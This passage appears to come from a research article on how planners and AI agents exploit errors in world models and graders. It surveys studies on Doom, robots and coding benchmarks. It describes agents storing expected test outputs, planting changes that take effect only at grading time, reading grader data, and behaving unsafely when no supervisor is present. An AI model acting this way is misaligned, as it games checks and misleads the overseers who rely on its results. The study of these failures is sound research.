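The planner chooses the corner plan. When it tries the plan for real, the predicted reward of 3 doesn't arrive, and training on that attempt can correct the model's error. When it blocks the camera, however, the measured reward matches the prediction, so training on more data only reinforces that plan.

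*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward has the same form. The paper proves that if an agent can freely adjust its action probabilities, every imperfect model is exploitable unless its scores put all policies in the same order as in reality or are all equal. The proof doesn't establish how large the reversals are, and some may be too small to matter.

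### Why search selects errors

Suppose plan i has a true return vᵢ and a predicted return vᵢ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Each prediction is right on average, but picking the highest one favours positive errors, as it does in Q-learning. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an option chosen this way is worth less, on average, than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased.

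The overestimate of the chosen plan can't exceed the largest of the N errors. For any λ > 0,

exp(λE[max eᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(λ max eᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λeᵢ)] = N exp(λ²s²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The second holds because one term of a sum of positive numbers never exceeds the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[max eᵢ] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λs²/2.

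The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln N). This bound holds even if the errors in different plans are dependent.

With four actions per step, there are N = 4ᴴ plans of length H. If each predicted step adds an independent error of 0.1, then s = 0.1√H.

| Plan length | Number of plans | s | Limit on the average overestimate | Average largest error, if independent |
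|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.32 | 1.67 | 1.54 |

Doubling the plan length doubles the limit, because s and √(2 ln N) each grow by a factor of √2. If each error distorts the next prediction and s doubles as a result, the ten-step limit is about 2.4.

Suppose immediate delivery is worth 1 and every other plan is worth 0. Among five-step plans, the highest predicted return for a worthless plan is about 0.73, so the planner usually delivers. Among ten-step plans, it is about 1.54, so the planner usually chooses a worthless plan instead.

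Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate according to its uncertainty. If true returns are spread around 0 with variance t², the best guess of a plan's true return is its prediction multiplied by t²/(t² + s²). With t² = 0.1, the ten-step prediction of 1.54 shrinks to 0.77. The one-step prediction for delivery has an error variance of 0.01 and shrinks from 1 to 0.91, so the planner chooses delivery again.

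### The setup action in a model-only exploit

In practice, prediction errors are largest in situations that the training data rarely covers, and an early action can lead the simulated plan into one. If the robot's data came from legitimate deliveries, no box ever reached the far corner. The model may correctly predict that pushing a box there earns nothing, but wrongly predict a reward for the three pushes that follow. The first push is then the setup, and the next three exploit the error.

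Suppose the error is 0.1 per step in familiar states and 1 per step in unfamiliar ones. A five-step plan that stays in familiar states has s = 0.22, while one that enters unfamiliar states after the first step has s ≈ 2.0, about nine times as much. The plan with the highest predicted reward will almost always be one that enters unfamiliar states early, because more steps remain in which the model can overestimate reward.

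*Deep SPI* (2025) gives a small example in which the policy that gathered the data rarely took one action. The world model assigns a reward of 20 to a state this action leads to, although the true reward there is negative. Planning in the model produces a policy that heads for that state and does worse than the data-gathering policy.

### Monsters that stopped firing

The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent played a scenario in the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers. They trained a second network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then evolved a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside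 this model, selecting for survival time.

In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the imagined monsters from firing during some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Such a movement brings no more immediate reward than any other step the controller survives, but it increases later reward by prolonging the game. Ha and Schmidhuber think this was easier because the controller's inputs included the model's internal state, which a player of the real game never sees.

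The model predicts a range of possible next states and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. But at a temperature of 0.10, the simulator was broken and the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so the evidence for a learned setup is the observed movement rather than that score.

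Higher temperatures make an exploit less reliable. If it needs 20 particular responses from the model and each occurs 90% of the time, it works in only 12% of games. A controller that has learned to dodge can adapt to whatever the model does. But too much randomness makes dodging hard to learn too, which may explain the lower scores at 1.30.

### Short imagined rollouts

Keeping imagined episodes short can limit how much error builds up over them. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each imagined rollout from a state the agent has really visited and continue it for only k steps. They train an ensemble of models, each on a different sample of the data, and use a randomly chosen member to predict each step.

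On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, and a fixed k of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The trained policy's returns in the model closely tracked its returns in the real environment, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate reward. Janner and colleagues conclude that short rollouts and an ensemble were enough to prevent model exploitation. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the method by adjusting rollouts based on estimates of where the model is reliable.

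Janner and colleagues' agent can learn over a long horizon despite its short rollouts, because it also trains a value function that passes reward back from one rollout to another, as Q-learning does. A two-box robot trained this way could still learn to block the camera, even if no single rollout contained the whole exploit. Short rollouts protect against the model's false predictions, but the agent can still learn exploits that work in the real environment.

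### Penalties for uncertainty

A planner can also subtract a penalty wherever the model's predictions are uncertain, which is commonly measured by disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose five models predict rewards of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for a push in the far corner. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves −0.2, and the planner has less reason to choose the corner. MOReL, a 2020 method that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* discusses, goes further by treating highly uncertain transitions as dead ends.

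This penalty fails if all the models make the same error, because their predictions then agree. It also discourages anything new, whether useful or harmful. If no box has ever blocked the camera in the data, the models' predictions of what follows may disagree, and the planner may leave the camera alone. Fetching a trolley for the first time would get the same penalty. Once the data includes a few blocked cameras, the predictions agree and the penalty no longer discourages blocking the camera.

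### Shorter horizons for less accurate models

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a planner with an inaccurate model can get more reward by looking less far ahead, even when computation is not a constraint. They distinguish the task's discount factor, γ_eval, from the planner's, γ.

They count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0, only immediate reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal (assuming no ties). As γ rises, the number grows to at least Aˢ⁻², where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. More candidates give the planner more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

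If the model has seen n samples of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1 − c the loss from planning with it is at most

(γ_eval − γ)R / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] √[ln(2SA|Π|/c)/(2n)],

where R is the largest possible reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness and falls as γ rises. The second is the cost of model error, which rises with γ and falls with more data. The number of policies appears inside a logarithm under a square root, as the number of plans does in s√(2 ln N).

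Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with γ_eval = 0.99. The best γ for planning was well below 0.99 on average and rose as the planner got more data. Similarly, in a tree-search planner, an intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth grew with the number of simulated trajectories.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how long a horizon is safe. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to wrong next states at any step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

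[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

For ε = 1, an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101. Making the horizon about ten times as long therefore requires a model with one hundredth of the error.

More recent planners also do best at moderate horizons. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. At 20 steps, the planner did 9% to 86% worse on three of the four tasks than at its normal setting of six.

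A short horizon also prevents real exploits that take more steps than it allows. But a designer who follows Jiang and colleagues' advice will lengthen the horizon as the model improves, and once the horizon reaches five steps, a two-box planner with an accurate model will block the camera.

### Longer searches on recent world models

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often planners end up with false plans. They ran planners on three publicly released world models and carried out the current best plan after every round of search. On a task that involved moving through a door between two rooms, plans from the cross-entropy method succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model predicted that the plans were getting closer to the goal.

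In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. This variation may explain why Agrawal and colleagues had found the cross-entropy method robust to model error, since they measured this on a maze task where Tian and colleagues also recorded no such failures. Agrawal and colleagues did find large errors in planners that follow the model's gradient, and they reduced these by training the model on data altered slightly to make its predictions as inaccurate as possible.

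Tian and colleagues' remedy uses a small network to estimate the actions needed to get from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't match these estimates. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. The predicted score itself separated failed plans from successful ones barely better than chance.

A model's average accuracy may not reveal the problem either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model and found that the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst for long-range planning. The versions also differed in how much history they used, so accuracy may not have caused the difference in planning performance.

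### Training robots and game agents in imagination

Policies still exploit errors in larger world models. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot entirely inside a model with 1.4 billion parameters to grasp and lift a box. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose without first taking hold of the box, and in the model the box jumped into its grasp. In another exploit, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it.

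The researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and retrained the model on recordings of the results. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of data, the final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations.

In a second task from the same project, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. A policy trained with PPO in 64-step episodes exploited the reward function by repeatedly approaching the cube and backing away to collect small rewards. Better predictions would not remove that incentive. The researchers had to lengthen the episodes to 128 steps to train the PPO policy they used on the real robot.

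*WoVR* (2026) warns of similar exploitation when developers train robot policies that take images and language as input. *HaWMPO* (2026) addresses this problem by penalizing the parts of a rollout where the world model's predictions are badly wrong.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that training in a learned world model can work. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, by practising in a model with two billion parameters. It did better than agents that only imitated the recordings. Any errors in the model did not stop the agent from learning a long plan that worked in the real game.

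### Language models as simulators

Language models can simulate the environment when the agent works in text. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses one to generate the responses of tools and other software. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), this kind of training beat training in the real environment on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks. The survey also describes a recurring failure it calls hallucination drift, in which the agent reaches situations the simulator was not trained on and the simulator's responses stop resembling those of any real environment.

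*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows how such an error can spread. In a simulated text adventure, an agent tried dancing in a closet. The simulator returned a message that dancing was impossible there, but still awarded ten points. The agent took the points as evidence that silly actions earn points, and tried singing next. The first false reward needed no setup, but it changed the agent's later actions.

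*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a result similar to the one in Doom. A language model played the user during the agents' training. When this simulated user's temperature was 0.1, the agents learned phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from that particular model, and their real competence fell. At a temperature of 1.0, their performance held up.

These experiments concern errors in the simulator, and a more faithful simulator would stop awarding points for dancing. But if a coding agent's real grader accepts weakened tests, a faithful simulation of that grader will accept them too, and the agent can learn to weaken tests before it ever works in a real repository.

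## Exploitation by language-model agents on longer tasks

Language-model agents now work on software projects for hours at a time, so researchers can check whether longer tasks lead to more exploitation. Length could affect how often agents exploit a task, how many steps their exploits take, or both. Most of the evidence comes from testing models after training, so it shows what agents do on long tasks better than it shows how they learned to do it.

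### Exploit rates and task length

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released up to late 2025 on tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In some tests, the agent had to complete up to seven tasks in sequence, each using the results of earlier ones. Shortcuts included reading information meant for the grader and making up a result to skip earlier work.

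Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks. The rate rose moderately up to length four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at length five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Thaman's explanation for the jump is that the agent can verify its own work on the first four tasks, but the grader checks the fifth against data or limits the agent can't see.

The sample is small. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, or 65 in all, so a rate of 8.1% is about five chains. Exploitation also rose with length in chains of simpler tasks, reaching 2.3% at length five. Those chains don't follow the same sequence of tasks, so the hidden check may not explain the whole trend.

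*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures task length by the size of the program an agent has to write. Its 30 tasks range from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests check the same features in combination. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. On tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

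The 90th percentile of the gap, which is less sensitive than the worst case to a single bad run, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size accounted for only about 21% of the variation.

The gap also includes honest mistakes. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Such a program is unfinished and its score is misleading, but it doesn't count as reward hacking under the definition used so far.

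One run did contain a clear exploit. An agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, and passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the version with the higher visible score. As with the evolved agents, selection on a total score was enough to favour the exploit, this time without any change to the model.

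The longer tasks also had fewer visible tests relative to the size of their code. The short tasks averaged 5,100 lines of reference code and 53 visible tests, or about 96 lines per test. The long ones averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or about 844 lines per test. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from thinner testing.

### Exploits that take many steps

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, provide some evidence of how elaborate exploits are, which neither exploit rates nor gaps in test scores show. They gave agents 20 projects, each of which they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Over 1,300 runs, the agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per run.

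The agent took at least one step toward an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. The graders caught all 132 submitted exploits, so none earned any reward. The researchers had searched for exploits before releasing the benchmark and fixed the weaknesses they found. They describe the rates as lower bounds because the audit would have missed any exploit that left no trace.

Several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more. In one, the agent worked for about 25 steps, decided that doing the task honestly was infeasible, and prepared a change that would take effect only during grading. The change earned no reward when the agent made it, so it resembles a setup action. A long attempt isn't necessarily an elaborate exploit, because the step count can include false starts. Desai and colleagues did not test which steps were necessary.

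These exploits still used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. An optimization horizon long enough to credit the honest work would therefore usually cover the exploit too.

*BenchShield* (2026) examines the order of steps within exploits across 456 agent runs, 314 of which contained reward hacking. It records the first visible condition that the agent later used. In the most common sequences, the agent gained control of something the grader trusted, then used it to supply a false reward or exploit a check that passes by default. Actions aimed directly at the reward almost never came first. This is good evidence that finished agents attempt exploits that begin with a setup, although the ordinary records rarely established whether an attempt had affected the reward.

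### Opportunities, missing checks and harder honest work

A longer task gives an agent more chances to come across an exploit. Suppose an agent exploits each task in a chain with the same probability h, independently of the others. The chance of at least one exploit in L tasks is

1 − (1 − h)ᴸ.

An h of about 1.7% matches Thaman's average of 8.1% at length five. The formula then gives a gradual rise, from about 6.5% at length four to 11% at length seven. Thaman instead reports a jump followed by a plateau. Greater opportunity alone therefore explains the results poorly, but about five exploited chains are too few to rule out that explanation. More opportunities can also lead to several exploits in one run, as in 80 of the 314 runs with reward hacking in *BenchShield*.

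Missing self-checks could produce a jump, because an agent that can't tell whether its honest work will pass has less reason to prefer it to an invented result. Zhao and colleagues tested a related idea by letting agents see tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Better feedback helped when the agent could use it, but some combinations were too hard to implement even when the agent could see the tests.

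Models also exploit tasks more often when the honest work is harder. Thaman compared standard tasks with harder versions that had more data, tighter limits and misleading files, but the same available exploits. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smallest increases could be due to chance, but the pattern across models is strong. The harder versions also added hidden checks, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of missing feedback.

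The *SpecBench* results for stronger models are consistent with this. Nearly all models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates. A larger task can even reduce exploitation if its size makes honest work easier. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports less reward hacking on machine-learning tasks with larger datasets, possibly because more data makes an honest pattern easier to learn.

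Task difficulty also affects training, because GRPO reinforces an exploit most when few other attempts pass. If agents rarely complete long tasks honestly, training on those tasks could reinforce exploits more strongly, even one-step exploits that don't require assigning credit across a long delay.

### Planning and past training

An agent can also work out a multi-step exploit during the episode. In the *SWE-Marathon* run with the delayed change, the agent explained in its written reasoning when the grader would restore protected files and why the change would still take effect. Among models that display their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an action, but it shows that some agents can describe both the setup and the later exploit before carrying out the plan.

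Such an agent may never have been rewarded for that particular exploit, but earlier training may still have taught it to plan or made it more willing to act on this kind of plan. Agents in *SWE-Marathon* attempted exploits that earned no reward, in tests that did not update the model, so their willingness to try must have come from earlier training, reasoning during the run, or both.

Behavioural tests of finished models can't separate these possibilities. Suppose two robots each block the camera in 90% of episodes. One learned to do so from whole-episode returns, while the other learned about cameras and graders from text and works out the plan each time. Running more episodes would measure the 90% rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show which robot learned in which way.

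Comparing models with different training histories narrows the possible explanations only if the histories differ in one respect. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised examples, exploited 0.6% of tasks. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, exploited 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But R1-Zero also lacked V3's supervised training, which may have discouraged exploits, so Thaman calls the comparison observational.

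*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases exploitation. Results in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning does this mainly when exploits earn reward during training. The experiments tested two models on programming problems whose tests conflict with the instructions. The first model's character training was based on assigned rules, and the second's on rules grounded in values. After reinforcement learning on tasks deliberately made easy to exploit, the first model's hacking rate on one benchmark was 52% and the second's was 13%. After ordinary coding training, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. On a second benchmark, ordinary training lowered both models' rates below their starting points.

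The same model can also behave differently with different tools and instructions. In a sample of failed *SWE-Marathon* runs, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one open-source set and 24% with OpenAI's own, a difference that further training of the model can't explain.

Each explanation requires a different experiment.

| Explanation | What the experimenter would change | Could finished models be enough? |
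|---|---|---|
| More opportunities | The number of places where an exploit is possible, with the same honest work | Yes |
| Harder honest work | The difficulty of the honest solution, with the same checks and exploits | Yes |
| Missing self-checks | Whether the agent can test its work before submitting it | Yes |
| Planning within the episode | How much the agent can reason before it acts | Partly, because less reasoning also makes honest work harder |
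| Credit carried back in training | Which earlier steps receive later reward | No |

Farquhar and colleagues made the comparison in the last row, but they used two-step tasks, so they couldn't test whether backward credit matters more as tasks get longer.

### Training over several turns

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) compared training on single replies with training on conversations. Their language model acted as a counsellor, and a reward model scored its replies by predicting which ones clinical psychologists would prefer. In single-reply training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the language model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%.

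In the longer version, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The episode's reward was the average of the scores for those replies, and training applied the same advantage to every reply. Training could therefore reinforce a reply that scored lower itself but set up higher scores later. Suppose the first reply lowered its own score by 1 but raised each of the next three by 0.5. The average would rise by (−1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.125, so training would favour that first reply.

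Baldo and colleagues did not report a setup of this kind, but they found the same overall pattern of rising reward and declining benchmark performance. Some of the exploits were the same as in single-reply training, including stacking several questions together and ending with a choice between two options. Reward hacking still occurred in longer episodes, but it did not necessarily involve a new kind of exploit.

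This is modest evidence against the idea that multi-turn training naturally leads to elaborate exploits. Each episode had only four replies, and the reward model scored each one, so a simple habit could earn reward every time and there was little need to learn a setup that gave up reward early. The judge that looked for known bad habits also checked each reply separately, so it was better suited to catching repeated phrasing than a plan spread across replies.

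In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on small grid games. Before training, the models performed poorly, and their visible reward did not diverge from a hidden measure of the intended outcome as much as it did after training. In a boat race, the two largest models learned to move back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps. Their visible reward reached about 22, while the hidden score stayed near 0.

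Çağatan and Zhao also replaced GRPO's whole-episode credit with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. In a game where a dangerous shortcut was penalised only when a supervisor was present, the models learned the same unsafe behaviour with either method. They conclude that the models had not explored the safe route, so finer credit had no good alternative to reinforce. This is direct evidence that better credit assignment doesn't always help an agent learn the honest strategy. But the exploit was an easy shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show whether better credit speeds up the discovery of a distant setup.

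### When setup actions first appear

Researchers would need to record setups during training to find out how agents learn them, but recent training studies mostly count completed exploits. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports an early run in which agents found copies of reference solutions that the designers had left in the environment. Agents did this in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. An attempt that used the exploit was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as one that didn't. These totals show why training might reinforce the exploit, but not when agents began to look for the copies.

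*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes training curves for four models, all of which learned to exploit coding tasks. The researchers had already told the models about the available exploits, either in the prompt or through earlier training on synthetic documents, so the curves show how quickly training reinforced known exploits, not how an agent discovers a setup. Similarly, Deng and colleagues define onset as the point when half of all attempts are hacks, and a setup could already be common by then. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) does not study exploits that work through a sequence of intermediate actions, leaving them to future research.

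A useful log would record, at every stage of training, how often the agent takes the setup action and how often it then completes the exploit. In the two-box example, the robot blocked less and less often until it was reliable enough at the later steps. An agent that could already plan the exploit might carry out both the setup and the exploit from its first successful attempt.

Timing alone would not establish the cause, because a pretrained model may already be good at the later steps, as in the loan task, and backward credit could then reinforce the setup immediately. Researchers would need a second training run with the same starting model, tasks and rewards, but without crediting the setup for later reward. If setups became equally common in both runs, backward credit would not be the main reason. If they spread only in the run that credited them for later reward, and the difference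 grew as the researchers lengthened the delay, that would link the effect of task length to long-horizon credit assignment.
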